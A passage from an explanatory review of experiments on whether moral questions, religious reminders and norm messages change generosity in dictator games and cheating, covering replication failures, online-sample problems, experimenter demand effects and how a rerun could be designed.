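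In the second experiment, dictators could also take money, as in John List's study, and the religious words again had no effect. In a new meta-analysis of all the available studies, the overall effect on dictator giving was close to zero.

Gomes and McCullough worked on both the 2015 and 2018 studies, so the two are not fully independent. But *God Is Watching You*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, also lists a failed 2017 replication by Miyatake and Higuchi with Japanese students. That result is harder to interpret because words such as "prophet" may mean less to students in Japan than in Canada.

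The wider literature on religious cues is less clear. Shariff and colleagues pooled 25 experiments on cooperative or helpful behaviour in general and found an average effect of g = 0.27, or 0.18 after correcting for publication bias. Van Elk and colleagues applied two other corrections to the same data. One largely supported the original conclusion. The other, which uses the tendency of larger studies to find smaller effects, gave an estimate that did not differ significantly from zero. These averages combine hidden cues with open ones, so they don't contradict the finding that unscrambling religious words has no effect on how much dictators give.

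### Writing about God openly

Billingsley and colleagues also tested an explicit reminder, which is closer to a moral question. Some participants spent five minutes writing about their beliefs and feelings about God, or about what the idea of God meant to them if they weren't religious. The control group wrote about things in their homes.

In the first experiment, the people who wrote about God gave 32 cents of their dollar and the control group gave 27 cents. The 5-cent gap is close to the effect of a moral question, but it wasn't statistically significant (g = 0.19, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.45). The Bayes factors were close to 1, so the data were about equally consistent with an effect and with no effect. When the researchers combined both experiments, they found a small effect among religious people and none among the others.

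Even this small effect is uncertain because different kinds of people may have remained in each group. Random assignment should have produced groups of similar size, but the first experiment's analysis included 88 people who wrote about God and 152 who wrote about their homes. Dropouts were more common in the essay groups than in the word-task groups, and the researchers excluded people whose essays were too short. Someone willing to write at length about God may be more generous, or more eager to please a researcher, than someone who gives up. In that case, the groups would have given different amounts even if the essay had no effect.

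### Recalling the Ten Commandments

Another famous experiment, by Mazar, Amir and Ariely in 2008, tested whether a moral reminder affects cheating. The 229 participants wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. They then had a few minutes to search 20 grids of numbers, each for two numbers that add up to exactly 10, such as 3.81 and 6.19. Two randomly chosen participants would earn $10 for every grid solved.

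Half of the participants handed in their work, so the researchers could check it. The others tore out the page, kept it and only reported a number. With 229 people and two winners, each false claim was worth about 9 cents on average.

*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with students in 25 laboratories around the world. The original researchers supplied materials and approved the plan. The table shows the average number of grids that people solved or said they had solved.

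| | Recalled books | Recalled commandments |
|---|---|---|
| Original, could cheat | 4.22 | 2.77 |
| Original, could not cheat | 3.06 | 3.12 |
| Replication, could cheat | 3.35 | 3.55 |
| Replication, could not cheat | 3.24 | 3.20 |

In the original experiment, people who could cheat after recalling books claimed about one more grid than people whose work was checked. Those who had recalled the commandments claimed no more than the checked group, which suggested that the reminder had stopped the cheating.

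The main analysis of the replication covered 4,674 people in the 19 laboratories that met the criteria. Among those who could cheat, 1,100 recalled the commandments and 1,194 recalled books. The commandments group claimed 0.11 more grids than the books group, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.31. (This estimate gives more weight to laboratories with more precise results, so it differs from the gap between the simple averages in the table.) In the original study, the commandments group claimed 1.45 fewer grids, about 16 times the largest reduction in the replication's interval.

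None of the 19 laboratories found a significant reduction, and their results differed no more than chance would produce. Verschuere and colleagues had expected the reminder to work better where students were more religious, but it didn't.

The replication is limited as a test of moral reminders because there was little cheating for a reminder to reduce. Without a moral reminder, people who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than people who couldn't, and the interval for that gap included zero. The gap in the original study was 1.16 grids.

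Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted solved grids. For people who handed in their work, the original study used the number the experimenters had checked, while the replication's main analysis used the number those people reported. When Verschuere and colleagues switched to the checked number and included all 25 laboratories, the gap between people who could and couldn't cheat rose to 0.56 among those who had recalled books. But it was 0.83 among those who had recalled the commandments, so there was still no sign that the reminder reduced cheating. Some people may also have solved a grid without marking the two numbers, which would make the checked count too low and make the other group appear to have cheated.

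The replication is therefore strong evidence that the original result doesn't repeat. It is weaker evidence about situations in which many people cheat.

### Messages about other people's honesty

*Requiem for a Nudge* (Dimant, van Kleef and Shalvi, 2020) reports widespread cheating in a preregistered experiment with 1,200 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. In each of 20 rounds of the "mind game", participants thought of a number from 1 to 6, saw the result of a digital die roll, and reported whether it matched their number. Each reported match paid 10 cents. The number existed only in the participant's head, so nobody could catch a lie.

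Before playing, participants read a true message about how earlier participants had behaved or what they approved of. The control group read only that earlier participants had completed the task. The working paper version of *Requiem for a Nudge* (Dimant, van Kleef and Shalvi, 2019) gives the wording of all four messages, shortened here.

| Message about earlier participants | Rounds reported as a match |
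|---|---|
| No information about honesty | 45.1% |
| The vast majority were honest | 45.0% |
| The "vast minority" were dishonest | 41.4% |
| The vast majority said one should be honest | 44.9% |
| The "vast minority" said one should not be honest | 46.7% |

Honest players would report a match in about 16.7% of rounds. The control group reported one in 45.1%, which means they lied in roughly a third of the rounds they had lost. None of the messages changed the rate of reported matches significantly (p = 0.134 for all groups together), and there was no sign of an early effect that faded.

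Dimant and colleagues chose their sample size to have more than a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.387, the size suggested by a pilot with 40 people. If the 1,200 people were spread evenly over the five groups, a comparison between one message and the control group had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.26.

That is only slightly below the effect of a moral question on dictator giving, about 0.3, so the experiment would probably have detected an effect of that size but could easily have missed one half as large. Dimant and colleagues write that no meaningful effect fits their data, which slightly overstates the result for the message about the dishonest minority. That message had an observed effect of about 0.1, with a margin of error of roughly 0.18 in either direction, so a true effect of 0.28 is still possible.

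The messages may also have conveyed something the researchers didn't intend. They meant "the vast majority were honest" and "the vast minority were dishonest" to mean the same thing. In a follow-up, 250 other people read one message each and guessed the real numbers for a bonus. People who read the first version guessed that about 81% had been honest, or 19% dishonest. People who read the second guessed that 39% had been dishonest, about twice as many, perhaps because some readers take the unusual phrase "vast minority" to mean a large minority.

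Dimant and colleagues argue that the messages had no effect because they didn't change the norm. Another 217 people read a message or the control text and then rated how appropriate lying would be, using Krupka and Weber's incentivised method. The messages made no significant difference to these ratings. But with five groups of about 43 people, this follow-up could reliably detect only large changes, of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so the ratings are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm it.

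The message said that a minority of participants were dishonest. Everyone had to write it down right after reading it, and some people wrote that a majority were. Those who got the message wrong had about 33% higher odds of reporting a match (p = 0.012). They may have distorted the message to excuse what they wanted to do, or they may have been careless people who also cared less about honesty.

### Has anyone repeated the moral question?

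Capraro and colleagues' question about what is morally right has had no comparable test. As of 2026, no separate team appears to have published a direct replication, and there appears to be no meta-analysis of the question across research groups.

The original team repeated the first part of the experiment while studying later games and found positive but smaller effects each time. This is encouraging, but Shariff and Norenzayan also confirmed their own result in a second experiment, and others still failed to replicate it. The original evidence for the moral question is stronger because each group had about 90 people instead of 25 and the effects are a believable size.

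The closest to an outside test is Kurschilgen's experiment in Bonn, where a similar question made dictators give up about twice as much money. But he used a different game and kept people's answers on the screen while they chose. People also gave more in experiments that instructed them to do what is morally right, some of them run by other teams. A moral message to dictators in *Sticky Influence* had no significant effect. These results make it unlikely that the whole effect is due to chance, but we can't tell from them how large it would be if someone ran the 20-cent game again.

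A direct replication would be easy to run. To have a 90% chance of detecting the 8-point rise that Capraro and colleagues estimate, researchers would need about 220 people who answer the question and 220 who don't. Planning for an effect half as large would be safer, because replications often find smaller effects than the original studies, but it would take almost 900 people per group.

### Why a moral question might still work

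The rules about cheating are clearer than the rules about sharing. Most people already know they shouldn't claim grids they haven't solved, so they learn nothing new about the task by recalling the commandments. The same was true of the participants who offered bribes in Birmingham. A prompt can therefore probably change giving in a neutrally worded dictator game more than it can change honesty.

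The failures still weaken one explanation for why moral questions work, which is that dictators give more to avoid contradicting their own moral view. This is very similar to Mazar, Amir and Ariely's belief that people cheat only as far as they can while still seeing themselves as honest, and that a moral reminder lowers that limit. The largest test of their reasoning on cheating found no effect, so the Ten Commandments experiment can no longer count as support for it.

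Billingsley and colleagues compared a subtle religious cue with an explicit one in the same study. The explicit cue had an effect of 0.19 and the subtle one −0.05, but the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The study therefore doesn't establish that religious words failed because they were too subtle, or that an explicit question would succeed.

The Ten Commandments reminder can't have failed because it was too subtle either, since people who write down moral rules know they are thinking about morality. But they didn't have to apply those rules to the grids, whereas dictators who answer a moral question have just judged the choice they face. This difference may matter, but it can't be essential if the charity experiment is right, because a question about a game people never played still raised their donations.

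Dimant and colleagues' participants read what other people had done or approved of, but did not have to form their own view. Messages about others can still change behaviour, as Human and Capraro's message about nine out of ten earlier players did in the trade-off game. Following that message cost players nothing, while honesty in the mind game cost them 10 cents in every losing round.

Cost can't be the whole explanation, since giving in a dictator game is costly too and moral questions seem to raise it. These studies can't show whether the type of prompt or the type of choice explains the difference, because no experiment has used the same prompts for both giving and cheating. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a question about their own view, a message about others or no prompt, and then to a dictator game or the mind game. If the question raised giving but left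 lying unchanged, the failures with cheating would be weak evidence against the giving results. If it also reduced lying, the difference would come from asking people for their own view instead of telling them about others.

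## What online samples can and cannot show

Anyone who reran the 20-cent dictator game would probably recruit participants online again, because it is cheap. People on Mechanical Turk work from home, finish within minutes and accept well under a dollar. Capraro and colleagues recruited 3,200 of them for their five experiments, and point out that they are more varied than the students who usually take part in laboratory studies. However, researchers can't see who is answering.

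### Careless and repeated answers

Some people take the same survey more than once to get paid again. Capraro and colleagues searched their data for repeated account IDs and IP addresses, which identify an internet connection, and kept only the earliest set of answers. They also excluded anyone who had taken part in one experiment from the later ones.

An IP check can miss workers who connect through a virtual private server, a rented remote computer with its own address. This became a widely discussed problem on Mechanical Turk in 2018, after the charity experiment took place in 2016 and the first results from both games came out in 2017. Some workers may already have been using such servers when those data were collected.

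Repeat participants mostly make a result look more certain than it is, because the analysis counts one person as two. Careless participants make the effect look smaller. Someone who picks at random from 0 to 20 cents gives half on average, with or without a moral question, so careless answers pull both groups' averages towards 50%.

The comprehension test is the main protection against random answers. If its answer options were the same eleven amounts, a random clicker would pass both questions once in 121 attempts. The control group's average of 21.2% also suggests that few people chose at random. About 6% of the people recruited for the dictator game and about 14% of those recruited for the prisoner's dilemma failed the test or took part twice.

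The test came before the moral question, so the question could have made the groups unequal only if people quit after reading it. The three groups of dictators ended up with 90, 94 and 98 people, which suggests that few people quit at that point.

The charity session in which the control group solved equivalent sums was less well protected, because only the prompted group's sums made people think about another player's interests. The test may therefore have added to the prompt's effect.

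### Americans giving to fellow workers

All the participants lived in the United States. The effect is unlikely to be limited to Americans, since a similar question also made dictators in Bonn give up more money.

A less obvious limitation is that the recipients in the games were also Mechanical Turk workers. In a preregistered dictator game with 2,337 crowdworkers, people favoured other Mechanical Turk workers over randomly selected strangers. A question about what is right might have more effect when the recipient is also doing small tasks for small pay. The charity experiment avoids this problem because the money went to people outside the platform, and the question raised giving there too.

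### Practised participants

Many Mechanical Turk workers have taken part in a lot of studies, and earlier research found that experienced participants can respond less to experimental treatments. Capraro and colleagues didn't measure experience, but they argue that their results are a lower bound, because a moral question should have a stronger effect on people new to such studies.

The measured effect is a lower bound on the effect among new participants only if nothing else inflates it. Suppose the question raises giving by 10 points among new participants and by 5 among practised ones, and half the sample is practised. The measured effect would be 7.5 points, which is too low for new participants. If participants' guesses about what the researchers want added another 4 points, it would be 11.5, which is too high. Chance probably did inflate the result, since every repetition of the original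 tests found a smaller effect.

It's also unclear how much participants' practice with studies matters. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, compared Mechanical Turk workers with a less experienced panel that matched the US population in age, income, gender and region. The researchers told some people in each group what result they expected or hoped to see. The effect of telling them differed between the groups by 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.16. Practised workers therefore don't seem much more eager to please, or much harder to influence, than less practised people.

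### Are 20 cents enough?

Participants in the 2019 experiments made decisions about 10 to 50 cents. Capraro and colleagues don't consider this a major limitation, because earlier work found that people behave much the same with small online stakes as with ordinary laboratory stakes. In *Economic Games on the Internet*, one of the works they cite, Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) compared $1 stakes with no stakes among 756 Mechanical Turk workers and judged the results comparable to those from laboratories. Another, *Gender differences in altruism on Mechanical Turk* (2018), is mainly about whether women give more than men, so its support is less direct.

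Average giving fits the claim fairly well. Without a prompt, dictators in the 2019 experiments gave 21.2% of 20 cents and, in the second game, 18.0% of 40 cents. In the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, two groups on the same platform with $1 each gave 28.2% and 31.3%. The two meta-analyses of dictator games found averages of 28% and 30%. The smallest sums produced the smallest shares, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people gave money away more freely when it hardly mattered.

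The evidence for the prisoner's dilemma is weaker. The 10-point gap in cooperation between the laboratory and Mechanical Turk wasn't statistically significant, but it is nearly as large as the 13-point effect of a moral question, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference large enough to matter here.

Larger stakes reduce generosity in some studies. Novakova and Flegr (2013) found in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* that players tended to offer a smaller share as the amount rose. When Mechanical Turk workers played the dictator game with $1, $5 or $10, the amount made very little difference to Americans' generosity, but players in India were less generous with $10.

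These comparisons only show how much people give without a prompt. The moral question could still lose its effect when more money is involved. Suppose people trade off money against doing what is appropriate, as in the model Gächter and colleagues used, and the question makes an equal split worth 5 cents more to them. With 20 cents to divide, an equal split costs the giver 10 cents, so the question offsets half the cost. With $20, an equal split costs $10, and 5 cents makes almost no difference.

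Americans don't give a much smaller share of $10 than of $1, as they would if doing the right thing were worth a fixed sum to them. People seem to value doing right more when more money is at stake. The effect of a moral question might grow in the same way, but testing this would take an experiment that varies both the question and the stakes.

Capraro and colleagues come closest to testing larger stakes in a session where participants could donate all or none of their 50-cent payment. They call this an extreme case because people feel entitled to money they have worked for. Donating was also inconvenient, since donors had to leave the survey and join another one. The moral question still had an effect, but 50 cents is much less than an ordinary charitable gift. Capraro and colleagues also acknowledge that a moral question may work differently when people give money they already have, rather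 than money they have just earned.

### How far a hint can move people

De Quidt and colleagues measured how large a demand effect can be by telling people what the researchers hoped to see. They ran eleven standard tasks online with about 19,000 people. In the dictator game, some dictators read a mild hint that the researchers expected them to give more than they normally would. The strong hint was "You will do us a favor if you give more". Other dictators read the same hints with "less" in place of "more". The table shows the average share of $1 that dictators on Mechanical Turk gave.

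| | No hint | Hint to give less | Hint to give more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild hint | 31.3% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Strong hint | 28.2% | 25.1% | 43.4% |

The mild hint to give more raised giving by 6.9 points, with an interval from about 3 to 11, and the moral question raised it by about 8. The samples are unusually comparable because both were US workers on Mechanical Turk, and the charity and mild-hint experiments both ran in July 2016. So telling people what the researchers expected had almost as much effect as asking them what is right.

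The moral question could still be more than a hint. De Quidt and colleagues meant the mild hint to be clearer than anything participants could work out for themselves in a typical experiment. Someone who answers a moral question has to infer what the researchers want, so the demand effect is probably smaller than 7 points. It could still be a large part of the 8:

measured effect = real effect + demand effect in the prompted group − demand effect in the control group

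If the question acts as a hint that adds 4 points and the control group gets no hint, only 4 of the 8 points are a real effect.

De Quidt and colleagues propose a way to test for demand effects. Researchers use hints to ask the prompted group to give less and the control group to give more. If the prompted group still gives more, a demand effect as strong as the hints can't explain the result. Researchers also reverse the hints to find the largest effect that fits the data. De Quidt and colleagues tried this on performance pay, which raised effort on a typing task by 0.69 standard deviations. The estimated range was 0.67 to 0.75 with mild hints and 0.23 to 1.21 with strong ones.

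The moral question has a smaller effect, which would be harder to distinguish from the effect of hints. If the question added 8 points whatever the hint, the figures in the table imply a range of about 2 to 14 points with mild hints and about −10 to 26 with strong ones. The range would probably exclude zero with mild hints but not with strong ones.

The mild hint to give less made no difference, and the strong one reduced giving by 3 points, compared with a 15-point rise when the hint was to give more. The difference is partly because dictators who already give nothing can't give less. People may also follow a hint more readily when it agrees with what they think is right, which makes demand effects and moral motives hard to separate in this game.

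### Newer evidence on hints

Later studies found much weaker responses. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, used the strong hint with 236 students in Pittsburgh, 756 people on Mechanical Turk and 732 on Prolific. Participants made eight decisions, including how much to donate to a local food bank. Asking for higher choices raised them by an average of 0.10 standard deviations among the students, 0.15 on Mechanical Turk and 0.10 on Prolific. In de Quidt and colleagues' experiment, the strong hint had raised dictator giving by 0.57 standard deviations. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that participants may have changed between 2016 and late 2020, or that the studies' designs and quality checks may explain the difference.

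In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,254 people on Prolific for three preregistered experiments, one of them a dictator game, and told some participants the hypothesis. This changed participants' beliefs about the hypothesis but not their behaviour.

A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that demand effects have limited potential impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. This is less reassuring for an experiment with a moral question than for most others. Economists usually try to hide what they are testing, for example by describing choices in neutral words, but a moral question itself points to what the researchers are interested in.

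The newer results also come from different people. If participants today ignore even an open request, a rerun in which the moral question still raised giving would be hard to dismiss as a demand effect. But the original results could still be a demand effect, because dictators on Mechanical Turk in 2016 did follow hints.

Small demand effects are also more likely to be statistically significant in large samples. Winichakul and colleagues found that opposing hints never reversed a real difference between two conditions. But in one task where they expected no difference, the hints produced a statistically significant difference in both online samples. The charity experiment had 1,662 participants, and its p-values imply effects of roughly 0.15 standard deviations for Emergency and 0.23 for Give for France. These effects are only a little larger than the shifts that a request for a favour produced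 online, so a demand effect could explain much of the rise in donations.

### Is pleasing the researcher a way of following a norm?

Capraro and colleagues reply that following a researcher's wishes is itself a kind of norm-following. This argument has some logic. Someone who gives more because they think the researcher expects it is responding to a belief about what another person approves of, which is close to the definition of an injunctive norm.

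This answer is reasonable if the aim is to explain behaviour inside the experiment. Outcome-based theories predict that neither a moral question nor a hint will change behaviour, so an effect from either is evidence against them.

Online samples give a much weaker answer about how people will behave elsewhere. Suppose one dictator gives 10 cents because the question made them think that sharing is right, and another gives 10 cents to help the researcher. They look the same in the data. A week later, the first might share with a colleague, but the second would have no reason to without a researcher to please.

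The same problem affects the evidence that the effect lasts. In the experiments with two games, the same researchers ran the second game a few minutes after the first. A participant who had guessed what the researchers wanted in the first game had the same reason to be generous in the second, even though the question no longer appeared. So a demand effect would carry over to the second game, just as a real change in motivation would.

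Participants may also be willing to give up only a little money to please the researcher. In the typing task, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that the wish to please raised effort about as much as a 20% increase in pay, from a base of 1 cent per 100 points. If a dictator would give up a few cents to please the researcher, that could noticeably change how they divide 20 cents but would have little influence on a $50 donation.

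If the question raises giving only by showing what the asker wants, it should add little to a charity's appeal, because everyone already knows that a charity wants donations. But in the charity experiment, the question raised donations compared with the control group. This is some evidence that the question does more than show what the asker wants, although it may also have made the researchers seem to care more about the answer.

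The Berkeley experiment's suggestion to contribute everything shows how to separate the two explanations. A similar control for the 20-cent game would tell some dictators "you could consider giving half". If the moral question raised giving by more than this sentence did, the question's moral content would probably matter.

### Looking good to others

Capraro and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that a moral question makes people think about their reputation. People may then give more to look good, even if their view of what is right hasn't changed.

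Capraro, Jordan and Tappin (2021), in *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?*, tested this idea with moral labels in four preregistered experiments with 9,601 people. Participants played the trade-off game with either moral or neutral wording, and then a trust game with a partner. Some knew that the partner would see their choice in the trade-off game. Looking moral should be more useful when a partner is deciding how far to trust you, so if people follow moral wording to protect their reputation, the wording should have a larger effect when the partner can see the choice.

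In the first three experiments, being observed didn't significantly strengthen the effect of the moral wording. The fourth tested whether the partner's presence was too weak to matter. It kept the same kind of observation but replaced the moral wording with information about what other people considered moral, and being observed did strengthen the effect of that information. Reputation therefore seems to matter much more when people learn what others approve of than when a label appeals to their own sense of right and wrong. This fits what Bašić and Verrina found when they made decisions public in Cologne.

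If this also holds for moral questions, reputation is unlikely to explain the effect of the personal wording, but it might explain some of the effect of the society wording. However, the 2021 experiments used labels rather than questions, and choosing the option with the moral label costs much less than giving away half of your money.

They also varied only whether a partner could see the choice. The researchers could see every choice, and on Mechanical Turk they can approve or reject a worker's submission. The 90% approval rule in the 2019 experiments helps keep out careless people, but it also selects people who have an approval record to protect. Participants may have known that their donation wouldn't affect their approval, but anyone who wasn't sure had a reason to look generous. Researchers could reduce this concern by stating clearly that they will approve all completed surveys, whatever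 people choose.

### Running the experiment again

A rerun could deal with several of these problems by randomly assigning people to four groups. Two groups would answer the moral question and two wouldn't, and one group in each pair would also read that the researchers expect people to give more than they normally would. If the question raised giving by about 8 points among people who had read this hint, a demand effect would be an unlikely explanation, because everyone being compared would already know what the researchers expected. The strong hint would be less suitable because it raised average giving to 43%, close to an equal split, which left little room for the question to add anything.

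Researchers would also have to deal with AI tools, which were hardly a problem in 2016. These tools can read a dictator game's instructions and answer the comprehension questions correctly, so passing the test no longer shows that a person has understood the game. The moral question doesn't help either, because participants choose from a list and leave no written answer to examine.

Random assignment would spread these automated answers evenly between the groups, but they could still distort the result. Suppose 20% of the answers come from an AI tool that always gives half, with or without a moral question. A true effect of 8 percentage points would then look like 6.4. The control group's average would also rise from about 21% to 27%, which is still normal for a dictator game, so the distortion would be easy to miss. If the tool instead gave more after reading a moral question, the experiment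 could find an effect even if the question didn't change what any person gave.

Repeating the experiment in a laboratory, where researchers can see who is answering, would be a useful check. Reliably detecting an 8-point effect would take roughly 440 dictators, who would divide only $88 in total, so the main cost would be bringing participants to the laboratory.
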